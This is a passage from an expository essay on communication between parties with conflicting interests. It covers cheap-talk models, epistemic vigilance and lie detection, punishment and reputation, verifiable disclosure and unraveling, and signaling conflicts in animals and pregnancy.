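| One signal for states 1 and 2, another for state 3 | 10.00 | 8.67 |
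| One signal for state 1, another for states 2 and 3 | 4.67 | 10.00 |
| Even compromise between the two codes | 7.33 | 9.33 |

Martínez shows that even the compromise can use signals that Skyrms's definition counts as deceptive. The "deceived" receiver still does better than it would without signals. On this view, sender and receiver jointly build one channel from states to acts that must serve both their needs, and it makes little sense to call a single signal manipulative.

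This is a good objection to judging signals one at a time, but it doesn't remove the conflict. The sender has a third signal and could separate all three states, so it doesn't merge the first two for lack of capacity. The codes in the second and third rows both convey 0.92 bits, although one favors the sender and the other the receiver, so the number of bits doesn't show whose interests a code serves. *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"* accepts much of the analysis but argues that people can still distinguish signals designed to describe the world from signals designed to control someone else's decisions.

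### What is proved about capacity

Crawford and Sobel's limit on useful messages applies to a single report about a single number, sent over an error-free channel. It doesn't extend to several rounds of talk or to linked decisions. Vora and Kulkarni's formula covers linked reports, but it assumes the receiver can commit to a decoding rule and counts only strings recovered with certainty.

The limit on how much the receiver can recover also depends on who commits first, as well as on the sender's preferences. For the one-symbol version of the problem, Deori and Kulkarni (2022) proved in *Information Revelation Through Signalling* that the receiver recovers at least as many symbols when the sender commits first as when the receiver does.

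Vora and Kulkarni (2023), in *Achievable Rates for Information Extraction from a Strategic Sender*, allow a chance of error that shrinks to zero as the strings get longer. They prove that even over a perfect channel, the highest reliable rate is in general below the channel's capacity. The rate measures how many different strings the receiver is prepared to decode correctly. At any reliable rate the receiver recovers nearly everything that occurs, so a rate below capacity doesn't mean that the receiver learns less. If the receiver tries to decode very unusual strings as well, the sender has more opportunities to lie and errors increase. For some preferences, however, no reliable rate exists, and with a two-symbol alphabet the chance of error then approaches 100% whatever the receiver does.

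Extra capacity can help even when interests differ, as ranking the towns shows, and none of these theorems rules that out. The theorems also don't support the fixed-goals claim, because all these models assume that preferences stay the same while the parties talk. If talking reduced the officer's bias from 0.05 to 0.01, the number of usable messages over the same channel would rise from three to seven, and the information conveyed would rise from 1.4 bits to about 2.6.

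## Checking and punishing: how receivers protect themselves

The agency in Crawford and Sobel's model can only interpret the officer's reports. It can't send someone to look at the flooded town, and it can't dismiss an officer who exaggerates. Many real receivers can check reports, punish exaggeration, or do both, which changes what a liar can expect to gain.

### Judging the source and judging the content

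Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from other people. They think the main danger is dishonesty. Other people make mistakes no more often than the listener does, and they know things the listener doesn't, so the listener could benefit from trusting their competence blindly. But a listener wants true and relevant information, while a speaker wants to produce an effect, and a falsehood sometimes produces it better. If listeners believed everything, speakers would mislead them whenever doing so helped the speaker, and listeners might do better to ignore speech altogether.

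Vigilance toward the source means asking whether a speaker is competent on this topic and well disposed toward this listener. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, who is reliable about Japanese prints except when she is selling one. Vigilance toward the content means asking whether a claim fits what the listener already believes. Someone who thinks Gil is a doctor and hears from Lucy that he is 22 has to doubt either Lucy or their own belief about Gil's profession. Sperber and colleagues argue that this check takes little extra effort because understanding a sentence already brings the relevant beliefs to mind.

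Listeners need both kinds of vigilance. If they judged only sources, they would have no defense against a trusted friend with a new reason to lie, and if they judged only content, they would reject most surprising truths, which are often the messages most worth hearing. Arguments help with surprising truths because listeners can assess the reasons without trusting the speaker. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have argued that human reasoning evolved mainly to produce and evaluate such arguments. This would explain why people look mostly for reasons that support their own side, a habit that helps them persuade skeptics but misleads them when they think alone.

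### What vigilance costs

Checking takes time and attention. Michaelian adds in *The Evolution of Testimony* that close questioning breaks the norms of conversation, so a suspicious listener may feel awkward and offend people.

Vigilance also makes listeners reject truths. Suppose 10% of messages are lies, and a listener judges both lies and truths correctly 54% of the time, roughly the average accuracy in laboratory studies. Out of 1,000 messages, the listener rejects 54 of the 100 lies and 414 of the 900 truths, so about 88% of the rejected messages are true.

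Ignoring people because they have a stake in the matter carries the same risk. Joan may know more than anyone else about the print she is selling, and a buyer who ignores her may miss a bargain. Her stake is a good reason to ask for more evidence, but it doesn't show that her claim is false.

### Why lies return

Suppose a check costs *g* and always exposes a lie, a believed lie costs the receiver *L*, and a share *s* of messages are lies. Checking a message saves *sL* on average, so checking every message pays if

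*sL* > *g*.

If *g* is 1 and *L* is 20, checking is worthwhile when more than 5% of messages are lies. If 20% are lies, a check saves 4 on average, so receivers check everything, senders no longer gain by lying, and the share of lies falls below 5%. A check then saves less than *g* on average, so receivers stop checking. Every lie now succeeds, and senders go back to lying.

There is a balance point between these extremes. Suppose that, compared with telling the truth, a successful liar gains *B* and a caught liar loses *P*. If receivers check a fraction *c* of messages, lying breaks even when (1 − *c*)*B* = *cP*. Checking breaks even when *sL* = *g*. Therefore

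*c* = *B*/(*B* + *P*) and *s* = *g*/*L*.

If *B* is 6 and *P* is 3, receivers check two-thirds of messages and 5% of messages are lies. Raising the penalty from 3 to 54 lets receivers check only 10%, but 5% of messages are still lies, because receivers check less as soon as lying becomes rarer. Lying does fall if checking takes less effort, or if receivers commit to keep checking when lies are rare, as a tax authority might with random audits. If receivers always checked 20% of messages, any penalty above 24 would make lying unprofitable.

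Whether receivers need to check messages depends on how many senders are tempted to lie. The table assumes that a true message is worth 10 to the receiver.

| Share of senders who would gain from a believed lie | Average value of believing everything, if checks are impossible | Average value of listening, if checks are possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | −5 | 8.5 |
| 10% | 7 | 8.5 |
| 4% | 8.8 | 8.8 |

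In the top row, receivers who couldn't check would stop listening, as Sperber and colleagues fear. In the middle row, vigilance is useful, but communication would continue without it. In the bottom row, receivers do best by believing everything. Much of the dispute about human vigilance is over which row most resembles ordinary conversation.

### Are people hard to fool?

Children become selective early. According to Sperber and colleagues, they notice misused words at 16 months and often contradict false statements by age two. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, found that three-year-olds already prefer information from a kind speaker to information from a mean one. Children did not understand until age four that a speaker described as a liar was saying something false. They kept getting better through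 the sixth year at recognizing a lie when they knew only that the speaker meant to deceive them.

Michaelian objects that the experimenters had told the children which puppet was mean or a liar. The studies therefore show that children can use a warning, but not that they can spot a liar without one. After seeing a stranger's face for a tenth of a second, adults give trustworthiness ratings that closely match those people give with unlimited time. But Michaelian points out that consistent impressions need not be accurate.

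Adults asked to tell lies from truths are right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One reason is that people look for the wrong signs. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64% of respondents said that liars look away. Michaelian cites a review of 46 studies that tested this belief. Five found that liars avert their gaze more than truth-tellers, six found the opposite and 35 found no difference.

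The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains these results with truth-default theory, which holds that people presume honesty unless something prompts them to suspect a lie. This presumption makes communication efficient and is usually correct, because most communication is honest, but it leaves people open to occasional deceit. In his first experiment on the subject, Levine found that participants still leaned toward belief after the researchers had made them highly suspicious. A person who believes every statement will be right only half the time in an experiment where half the statements are lies, but 96% of the time in a community where 4% are lies.

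Other experiments seemed to show that belief is automatic. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues gave people made-up statements about words in Hopi, a Native American language, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. People distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. But learning that "a Monishna is a star" was false had no further implications. The effect disappeared when later researchers used statements whose falsity did have implications, such as "Patrick is a good father".

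Truth-default theory accounts well for poor lie detection, and the rarity of lies explains why trusting people aren't constantly deceived. The theory leaves open why lies are rare if they are so hard to detect. Michaelian credits the honesty of speakers and gives vigilance only a minor role. Sperber replies in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013) that this honesty is largely an effect of vigilance.

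Both views are consistent with few lies and little checking. In the model above, a penalty of 54 keeps lies at 5% even though receivers check only one message in ten. A better test would be to remove receivers' ability to check, keep everything else the same, and see whether senders lie more.

The 54% figure also measures only how well people judge a statement when they hear it, and a lie can be exposed weeks later when the facts come out. The same limit applies to the finding, noted by Michaelian, that people do no better with partners and friends than with strangers. Judging content may be easier than judging demeanor. Marsili (2025), in *How online misinformation works*, cites studies that found people generally good at telling fake news from real news. That supports Mercier's broader view that people are hard to fool, at least when they can compare a claim with what they know.

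### Free signals and punished liars

Punishment can keep even cost-free signals honest if liars are often caught eventually. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, give the example of male sparrows, which have a black throat patch called a bib. A larger bib indicates a better fighter and takes almost no resources to grow, but other birds attack those whose bibs exaggerate their strength. A rival can test a bib by coming closer or starting a fight. A peahen can't test a peacock's genetic quality this way, because it shows only later, in the survival of her chicks. Lachmann and colleagues therefore predict low-cost signals where interests coincide or receivers can verify the message, and costly signals elsewhere.

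Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale tested the effect of false badges in paper wasps in 2004. The black marks on a female's face vary with her size and dominance. They altered the marks of some wasps and staged contests between strangers. Winners were considerably more aggressive toward losers with altered faces than toward losers in the control group. Marsili cites the experiment as evidence that retaliation keeps deceptive badges from evolving. The experiment shows that a false badge brings a penalty, but not that the penalty outweighs what a cheat gains.

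Punishment is especially important for language, because the cost of a sentence can't come from its words. Lachmann and colleagues imagine someone asking a relative for one, two or three goats, rabbits or apples. If the word "two" were costly enough to stop a person who needs one goat from asking for two, it would be too costly to use for apples. A listener who punishes lies can respond to the whole sentence, so speakers can combine low-cost words freely.

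Listeners can also choose which falsehoods to punish. If a car gets 20 miles per gallon, a buyer will be angry with a dealer who claimed 30, but probably not with one who claimed 10.

If birds often misread bibs, they attack honest rivals too, so signaling honestly becomes more dangerous. Clearer signals reduce these mistakes, though honesty still depends on the penalty for cheating.

### When exaggeration has a price

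Many penalties are mild enough that people exaggerate anyway. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds such a penalty to Crawford and Sobel's model. It could come from audits, the work of falsifying records or a dislike of lying.

Suppose the field officer, who wants each town to get *b* more than its need *θ*, now loses *k*(*m* − *θ*)² by reporting a need of *m*. If the agency can work out the true need from each report, the officer gains nothing by changing the report slightly only if

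*k*(*m* − *θ*)*m*′(*θ*) = *b*,

where *m*′(*θ*) is how fast reports rise with need. An officer whose town needs nothing tells the truth. As need rises, the exaggeration quickly levels off near *b*/*k*.

If *b* is 0.05 and *k* is 1, an officer whose town needs $500,000 asks for about $550,000, and the agency sends $500,000. The exaggeration doesn't mislead the agency, but if the officer honestly asked for $500,000, the agency would assume the town needed only $450,000. Reports can't exceed $1 million, so officers whose towns need more than about $930,000 all report the maximum.

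Both sides still do better than when lying carries no penalty. The agency's average loss falls from 0.0159 to about 0.00003, and the officer's falls from 0.0184 to about 0.0049, including the penalty for lying. Kartik shows more generally that senders with low values reveal their values, while those with the highest values share messages. As the penalty for lying grows, senders exaggerate less, fewer of them share the top messages, and reports approach the truth.

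A literal falsehood may deceive nobody, so it matters whether a penalty targets false statements or false beliefs. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, compare the two penalties in a model where the official language describes reality imperfectly, as when a job applicant's grades don't quite match the applicant's ability. Stricter penalties for false statements reduce exaggeration, but they also make the applicant stick to the misleading grades, so the employer learns less. Stricter penalties for creating false beliefs make reports more informative and more exaggerated.

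They also find that communication becomes fully revealing as the penalty for literal lies approaches zero without reaching it. But exaggeration then grows without limit, and the sender would probably refuse to communicate if given the choice. Bertomeu (2026) finds a similar pattern in *Private Languages* when senders face a penalty for departing from a standard that only they can see, such as an analyst's own valuation model.

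### Reputation in repeated talk

A receiver who hears from the same sender repeatedly can punish a lie by ignoring later reports. An officer who adds 0.05 to one report and is believed gains 0.0025. If the agency then ignored every later report, the officer would lose an extra 0.083 per town, about 33 times as much. An officer who expects to report on even a few more towns therefore has reason to be honest.

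But the agency would also lose 0.083 per town by carrying out the threat. After a lie, the agency and the officer would both prefer to start again, and an officer who expects this has little reason to fear the punishment. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, study cases where the parties can always agree to drop a punishment that hurts them both. They assume that each problem is new and that the truth comes out after each decision. The threat to stop listening could give the receiver its best possible result, but no arrangement that survives renegotiation comes close to that result.

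The receiver has to compromise. For example, the officer reports truthfully and the agency sends somewhat more than the town needs. If the officer lies, the agency can give needy towns unusually small grants for a while, as long as the officer reports truthfully during that time. This hurts the officer more than the agency, so the agency has no reason to end the punishment early. The agency gets honest reports but pays for them with larger grants, and the officer still wants more than the agency would choose.

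An agency with several officers to choose from would be in a stronger position because it could easily replace a liar. Marsili describes similar behavior in ground squirrels and vervet monkeys, which ignore individuals that often give unreliable signals.

### Detection, memory and someone willing to punish

Speakers can make lies harder to detect or prove. Marsili gives the example of a driver who suggests to a police officer that it might be best to "take care of the ticket here". If the officer objects, the driver can claim to have meant something innocent. People who repost a false story online can similarly deny that they were endorsing it. But a sender can also make detection easier by providing evidence that can't be falsified.

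Punishment also depends on memory, since a liar whom nobody recognizes can start afresh with each listener. Gossip spreads that memory through a group, so one lie can damage a speaker's standing with people who never heard it. This is an exception to the premise that a better channel changes neither party's payoff, because a channel that reaches a speaker's future partners can reduce the payoff from lying without changing what anyone wants.

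But people who gossip have interests too. Sperber and colleagues think that listeners can judge gossips fairly well in a small group, where many people know the person being discussed. In large populations, people often accept a reputation only because others do. Institutions such as courts and scientific peer review can check claims more systematically, although some institutions protect established authorities instead.

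Checking and punishing also burden whoever does them, and Lachmann and colleagues leave open why punishers would accept that burden. A dominant wasp may benefit directly by defending its rank, and honeybee workers gain by eating eggs that other workers lay. But a bystander usually does better by letting someone else punish a liar.

Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026) simulate this problem in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* with 900 agents that tend to copy more successful ones. Deceivers gain 0.1 from truth-tellers, who don't check. Investigators, who are honest and do check, gain 0.15 from deceivers. Truth-tellers gain 0.25 relative to investigators because checking reduces investigators' payoffs. In each pairing, the other agent loses the same amount. Deceivers therefore spread among truth-tellers, investigators spread among deceivers, and truth-tellers spread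 among investigators. The population kept cycling on all three kinds of network in the main tests.

Song and colleagues report that a penalty for exposed deceivers didn't end the cycle. But their formula doesn't test harsher punishment, because the supposed penalty, *ε*, reduces what a deceiver loses. With the payoffs above, a deceiver loses 0.15(1 − *ε*) to an investigator, so raising *ε* from 0 to 0.8 cuts the loss from 0.15 to 0.03. The mix at which all three strategies do equally well moves from 50% deceivers, 30% truth-tellers and 20% investigators to about 66%, 8% and 26%, which matches the shift away from truth-telling in the simulation.

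Their other, more informative experiment added agents that never change strategy, to represent AI systems deployed against deception. On a square grid, when 13% of all agents were permanent truth-tellers, 85% of the others ended up as deceivers, because deceivers always had someone to exploit. With 29% permanent investigators instead, 66% of the others ended up as truth-tellers. The permanent investigators kept checking when lies were rare, which ordinary receivers have no incentive to do.

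## Evidence that cannot be faked: disclosure and what silence reveals

Audits and penalties make lying risky, but some messages can't be falsified at all. A car dealer, for example, can show a buyer an inspection certificate or withhold it, but can't alter it. Two 1981 economics papers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, analyze what happens when a sender can withhold a message but can't falsify it. Both conclude that a sender who would rather keep the buyer ignorant may end up revealing everything.

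### How silence unravels

Suppose five sellers have cars of quality 1 to 5, worth $1,000 to $5,000 respectively. Buyers can't judge a car's quality, and they pay what they expect the car to be worth. If sellers could do nothing but talk, all five would say "5", and buyers would pay $3,000, the average value, for every car.

Now give each seller a certificate that states the car's quality. At first nobody shows one, so buyers price silence at the average.

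| Sellers still silent | Price of a silent seller's car | Who gains by showing a certificate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

By the last row, silence tells buyers as much as a certificate would.

Milgrom proves the same result without these rounds. Any seller can get at least the car's true value by showing the certificate. Buyers who understand how sellers behave pay what the cars are worth on average, so the five prices must add up to the total value, 15. Since no seller gets less than the true value, none can get more without pushing the total above 15. The proof also covers vague statements, as long as they are true. If a salesman says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer concludes that the product barely meets it. Milgrom calls this "extreme skepticism".

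Crawford and Sobel's model, in which the sender can say anything without penalty, always has an equilibrium where the receiver ignores the sender. Milgrom's disclosure model rules this out because a buyer who sees precise and relevant evidence has no reason to disregard it.

Every seller wants the highest price whatever the car is worth, so the sellers have no common interest with the buyers in what the buyers believe. Sellers 1 and 2 earn less than they would if nobody could prove anything, and sellers 4 and 5 earn more. This refutes the silence claim, the view that no information passes between agents in conflict. It is consistent with the support claim, which includes evidence of this kind among the supports. If sellers filled in the certificates themselves, buyers would receive the same papers but learn nothing from them.

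### What stops the unraveling

The argument holds only if buyers know that every seller has a certificate and wants a high price, buyers draw the right conclusion from silence, and showing the certificate is free. The table changes one of these conditions at a time. It assumes many sellers at each level of quality, all silent at the start.

| What changes | Who withholds evidence | Value that receivers infer from silence |
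| --- | --- | --- |
| Showing a certificate costs 0.6 | Qualities 1 and 2 | 1.5 |
| Half the sellers have no certificate | Qualities 1 and 2 | 2.57 |
| Half the buyers think silence means nothing | Qualities 1 and 2 | 2.25 on average |
| Half the owners want a low valuation | Qualities 1 and 2 among those who want a high valuation, 4 and 5 among the rest | 3 |

Whether a seller discloses depends on buyers' expectations as well as the cost. If showing the certificate costs 0.6, a seller of quality 2 gets 1.4 by showing it and 1.5 by staying silent. If buyers had assumed the worst from the start, the same seller would have shown it, because staying silent would have brought only 1.

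In 1985, the economist Ronald Dye studied senders who may have no evidence. A buyer can't tell an honest seller who has no certificate from one who is hiding a certificate. Even if only one seller in ten lacks a certificate, buyers value a silent seller's goods at 1.71, so sellers of quality 1 do better to hide their certificates. Milgrom recognized this problem. His 1981 theorem in effect assumes that buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

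In the third row, the naive buyers pay 3 for a silent seller's car and the others pay 1.5. The naive buyers lose money, and their mistake keeps the other buyers from learning which silent sellers have the better cars.

The last row describes owners who may want a high valuation because they are selling or a low one because they pay tax on the car. "Assume the worst" then gives no guidance, because the worst case is a low value if the owner is selling and a high value if the owner is paying tax. *Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018) studies uncertainty on the sender's side, where the sender stays silent because it doesn't know what its audience prefers.

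### Receivers who trust silence

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin tested the theory in a simple laboratory game. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. The researchers also asked both sides what they expected. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they thought receivers would respond, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not skeptical enough about what senders had withheld, so withholding was a sensible response. The theorem may describe experienced buyers better than first-time ones.

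An extra source of information can leave receivers knowing less. Chen and Jin (2026), in *When Public Signals Backfire*, showed receivers a public signal correlated with the sender's private information, as an online rating might be. The more favorable this signal was, the less senders disclosed, because receivers who heard nothing from the sender moved their guesses toward it. According to Chen and Jin, the loss of information is greatest when the correlation is intermediate, because the public signal then changes what receivers believe but is too noisy to replace what senders would have disclosed.

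### Choosing which evidence to show

A newspaper can mislead its readers without printing anything false if it has fifty true stories about a politician and room for three. Milgrom proved that when a buyer can take in only *k* of a salesman's *N* pieces of data, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the *k* most favorable ones.

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 414 students in New York. A sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow, each equally likely, and drew some balls marked A, B, C or D. In the red urn, 45% of the balls were A's and 10% were D's, and in the yellow urn these shares were reversed. The sender could show the receiver a limited number of the drawn balls but could not alter them. The receiver then stated the probability that the urn was red. Receivers earned more for accuracy, and senders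 earned more when the stated probability was higher.

If the sender may show only one ball and picks the best, the value of an A depends on how many balls the sender could choose from.

| Balls drawn | Chance of having an A to show, red urn | Chance of having an A to show, yellow urn | Chance that the urn is red, given an A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45% | 10% | 82% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 65% | 60% |
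| 50 | nearly 100% | 99.5% | 50% |

Receivers who saw an A gave an average probability of 82% when the sender had drawn one ball and 64% when the sender had drawn fifty. They understood that senders were selecting but didn't allow for it enough, and their guesses were too high across all six versions of the game.

The experiment also tests how much information a wider channel adds. Farina and colleagues measured how informative senders' messages were by correlating the urn's color with the guesses that an ideal receiver, who knows how senders behave, would make.

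| Balls drawn | Sender may show | Predicted correlation | Correlation in the experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.39 |

Letting senders show three balls instead of one nearly doubled the correlation when they had ten balls, but made almost no difference when they had fifty. With ten balls, a sender has three A's to show 90% of the time if the urn is red and only 7% of the time if it is yellow, so three A's are strong evidence of a red urn. With fifty balls, a sender with a yellow urn can show three A's 89% of the time. The benefit of showing more balls therefore depended on how scarce favorable evidence was when the urn was yellow.

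Messages from senders with fifty balls were more informative than the theory predicts, mainly because some senders chose not to mislead. Among senders who could show three balls, Farina and colleagues classed 9% of those with ten balls and 17% of those with fifty as averse to deception. These senders showed their best balls when the urn was red and often their worst when it was yellow. They earned about 32 points a round with ten balls and 51 with fifty, compared with 60 and 65 for senders who played close to the predicted strategy. They apparently cared about something besides points, so their honesty is evidence of a partly shared interest, not an effect of the game's rules.

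A law requiring senders to show as many balls as the rules allow would change little in the games with fifty balls, where senders already showed at least 97% of that number. They could still choose which balls to show.

### Restaurants that could decline a grade

In October 2011, Maricopa County, Arizona, began letting restaurant managers choose whether to receive a hygiene grade from A to D and have it posted online. Inspectors arrived unannounced and asked for the manager's decision before starting the inspection. Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) examined about 65,000 of these inspections in *Incomplete Disclosure*. Managers agreed to a grade in 58% of them. They agreed in 66% of the inspections that earned an A, 49% of those that earned a B and 30% of the rest.

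This fits the idea that better sellers disclose more, but the unraveling stopped far short of the worst sellers, and the very best restaurants disclosed less often than those just below them. Restaurants with no violations in their most recent inspection accepted a grade 60% of the time, while those that earned an A despite one to three minor violations accepted one 67% of the time.

Bederson and colleagues think that the best restaurants were countersignaling, or showing confidence by leaving out good news. For example, a job applicant who expects a glowing reference might not mention good grades, since weaker applicants need to mention theirs. As evidence, they found that among A restaurants, those with better inspection histories and better records on the review site Yelp were less likely to accept a grade. They found no such pattern among the other restaurants.

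The county's scheme is only a rough test of Grossman and Milgrom's argument. Managers decided before they knew the result, although a restaurant that had earned an A last time had a 73% chance of another. The county also published the details of every inspection, so a determined diner could work out the missing grade. And because declining was the default, some refusals may only mean that an employee couldn't find the manager. The data show that disclosure can remain far from complete even when it is free and truthful, but not how much of the gap comes from countersignaling.

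### Signals tied to the body

Some animal signals are hard to falsify, much as certificates are. Biologists call a signal an index when it is physically tied to the quality it shows. For example, a red deer stag's roar has deeper resonances when the passage from his voice box to his mouth is longer, and a bigger stag has room for a longer passage. A small stag sounds small because of his anatomy, not because he chooses to be honest or gives something up to be believed.

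Some indices, unlike verifiable messages, can't be withheld. A stag can't hide his size from a rival standing next to him, but he can decline to roar. If rivals assumed silent stags were average in size, stags slightly above average would gain by roaring, as long as it took little effort. Silence would then become a sign of a smaller stag, much as it became a sign of a worse car.

In 2015 the philosophers Simon Huttegger, Justin Bruner and Kevin Zollman argued that the sharp line biologists draw between indices and signals that a sender can fake is an artifact of simplified models, and that real signals are fakeable to different degrees. The stag's roar supports their view. In 2001 the biologists Tecumseh Fitch and David Reby reported that stags pull the voice box down toward the breastbone as they roar, which makes them sound bigger. Anatomy limits how much they can exaggerate their size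 this way.

A small calculation shows how the difficulty of faking can stand in for other costs. Suppose half of all stags are strong, every strong stag can produce a deep roar, and a weak one that tries succeeds with probability *f*. If every weak stag tries, a deep roar raises the chance that the stag is strong from 50% to

1/(1 + *f*),

which is 95% when *f* is 0.05 and 67% when *f* is 0.5. Now suppose that trying costs a weak stag *e* and success is worth 10. He gains by trying only if 10*f* > *e*. If faking always works, it takes a cost of 10 to deter him, but if it works one time in twenty, a cost of 0.5 is enough. A perfect index is the extreme case in which *f* is zero and honesty needs no cost at all.

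Human evidence also varies in how easily it can be faked. Milgrom suggests that a salesman's data might be verifiable through a product demonstration or because of truth-in-advertising laws. A demonstration works like an index, while the laws deter lying by punishing it. The support claim lists evidence and penalties separately, but many documents that seem impossible to fake are reliable partly because forgers risk prison.

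### Known facts and opposed goals

Disclosure can also change how the sender behaves. Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurant windows in 1998. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie found that inspection scores rose afterward, customers became more responsive to hygiene, and fewer people went to the hospital with foodborne illnesses. Customers moving to cleaner restaurants did not fully explain the health improvement, so restaurants probably became cleaner.

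Owners now had more reason to want a clean kitchen, as diners did, because a dirty one drove customers away. But an owner who could get an A without cleaning would still save money that way, and would gain by misleading diners about anything the inspector didn't check. By the test in the first section, owners and diners remain separate agents with separate goals. The same is true of the seller of the worst car and its buyers. They know exactly what the car is worth, but the seller would still take 5 for it.

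A certificate describes a car or a kitchen but doesn't reveal what the owner will want tomorrow. Agents that can show each other their code may be able to disclose more, because the code determines how they will act.

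## Mother and fetus: hormone signals between partly related parties

A fetus can't prove to its mother how much food it needs. It can only signal with hormones. The placenta, which grows from the same fertilized egg as the fetus, sits in pools of the mother's blood and releases hormones directly into her circulation. Her blood feeds both her and the fetus, and each has a strong interest in the other's survival. For these reasons, biologists commonly saw pregnancy as cooperation.

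### Why a mother and her fetus can disagree

In 1974 the biologist Robert Trivers argued that offspring evolve to demand more than their parents evolve to give. A mother is equally related to all her children, so selection favors mothers who feed one child only while it gains more than the others lose. A gene in a fetus has at most an even chance of being in a given brother or sister, so selection favors fetuses that keep taking from the mother until their siblings lose at least twice what they themselves gain.

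An example with invented numbers shows the size of the disagreement. Suppose that after *x* units of nutrients, the next unit is worth 10 − *x* to the fetus, and that every unit costs the mother's later children 4. If selection on a gene counts those children at a weight of *w*, it favors stopping when 10 − *x* = 4*w*, or

*x* = 10 − 4*w*.

| Whose genes | Weight on later children, *w* | Transfer that selection favors |
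| --- | --- | --- |
| The mother's | 1 | 6 |
| The fetus's, inherited from the mother | 0.5 | 8 |
| The fetus's, inherited from the father, if he also fathers the later children | 0.5 | 8 |
| The fetus's, inherited from the father, if another man fathers them | 0 | 10 |

The parties agree about the first six units, so their conflict is partial. A better connection between mother and fetus would not change these numbers, because they depend only on which genes the relatives share. The last row also shows that genes within the same fetus can have conflicting interests. *Evolutionary conflicts in pregnancy and calcium metabolism* (Haig, 2004) also considers the maternal genes that the fetus did not inherit. Such a gene could benefit from an early miscarriage if that raises the mother's chance of conceiving a child that does inherit it.

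Trivers suggested that conflict over birth weight might be more intense than conflict over nursing. Furness (2025), in *Maternal-fetal conflict and the timing of birth*, examined about 3.6 million single births in the United States in 2022. Newborns weighing 3,500 to 3,700 grams were the least likely to die, but the average newborn weighed 3,272 grams. A compromise between the best birth weight for the baby and the best for the mother would produce this gap. The evidence is indirect, though, because illness and early birth also make babies small.

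### Placental lactogen and the mother's insulin

Haig (1993) applied this reasoning to the fetus in *Genetic conflicts in human pregnancy*, and in 1996 he wrote about placental hormones in particular. He predicted that fetal genes would evolve to draw more nutrients from the mother, that maternal genes would evolve to resist, and that the conflict would escalate.

The standard example is human placental lactogen, which appears in the mother's blood at about six weeks. It makes her tissues respond less to insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood, so more glucose stays in her blood and can cross the placenta. Her pancreas compensates by making more insulin, which brings her glucose back down. If she can't make enough, she develops gestational diabetes, which Haig interprets as a failure to counter the fetus.

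*Metabolic associations of human placental lactogen in pregnancies at high metabolic risk* reports that the placenta makes about a gram of this hormone a day near term, far more than the output of any other protein hormone, and that blood levels peak at 5,000 to 7,000 nanograms per milliliter.

Maternal resistance could have driven up the placenta's hormone output. Suppose the hormone's effect equals its level multiplied by the mother's sensitivity. If her sensitivity halves, the placenta can restore the effect by making twice as much hormone. After ten rounds, it makes 1,024 times as much, with the same effect on the mother's glucose as at the start. This is the arms race that Krebs and Dawkins predicted between senders and resistant receivers. It slows when making the hormone takes a lot of resources, or when the mother needs her sensitivity for something else. High output alone doesn't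 prove that an arms race happened, since a hormone that binds weakly to its receptor would also need a high dose.

### Keeping the pregnancy going

The interests of mother and embryo may also differ over whether a pregnancy should continue. After ovulation, a temporary gland in the ovary makes progesterone, which maintains the lining of the uterus. The gland normally shuts down after about two weeks, and the woman has a period. An implanted embryo prevents this by releasing chorionic gonadotropin, which keeps the gland working.

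A mother loses time and energy by carrying an embryo that will die later, while the embryo gains nothing if the pregnancy ends early. If healthy embryos can make more of the hormone, mothers do better by requiring a lot of it to continue the pregnancy. Stadtmauer (2025), in *Proximate and ultimate causes of pregnancy sickness*, finds it plausible that the hormone evolved to prevent this kind of rejection.

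Stadtmauer also reports that mutations in the ancestors of apes and Old World monkeys made the hormone last three to four times as long in the blood. At a steady rate of release, a longer-lasting hormone reaches a proportionally higher level, so an embryo with the new version would have seemed to produce three to four times as much as it did. Once all embryos had the new version, the level could again distinguish strong embryos from weak ones, but only if mothers raised their threshold. The longer-lasting hormone is evidence that the fetal signal grew stronger, but it doesn't show that mothers raised their threshold in response.

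### One fetus, two sets of interests

Genomic imprinting is a chemical marking of genes that makes cells use only the copy from one parent. In fetal mice, the copy of *Igf2* inherited from the father makes a growth factor. The copy of *Igf2r* inherited from the mother makes a receptor that *Imprinted Grb10, encoding growth factor receptor bound protein 10, regulates fetal growth* describes as a sink for that growth factor. *The role and interaction of imprinted genes in human fetal growth* reports that mice without a working *Igf2* are unusually small and mice without *Igf2r* are unusually large. Hughes, Frago and colleagues (2013) report in *Maternal Transmission of a Humanised Igf2r Allele* that mice lacking the mother's copy of *Igf2r* die around birth, so unrestrained growth is bad for the father's genes too.

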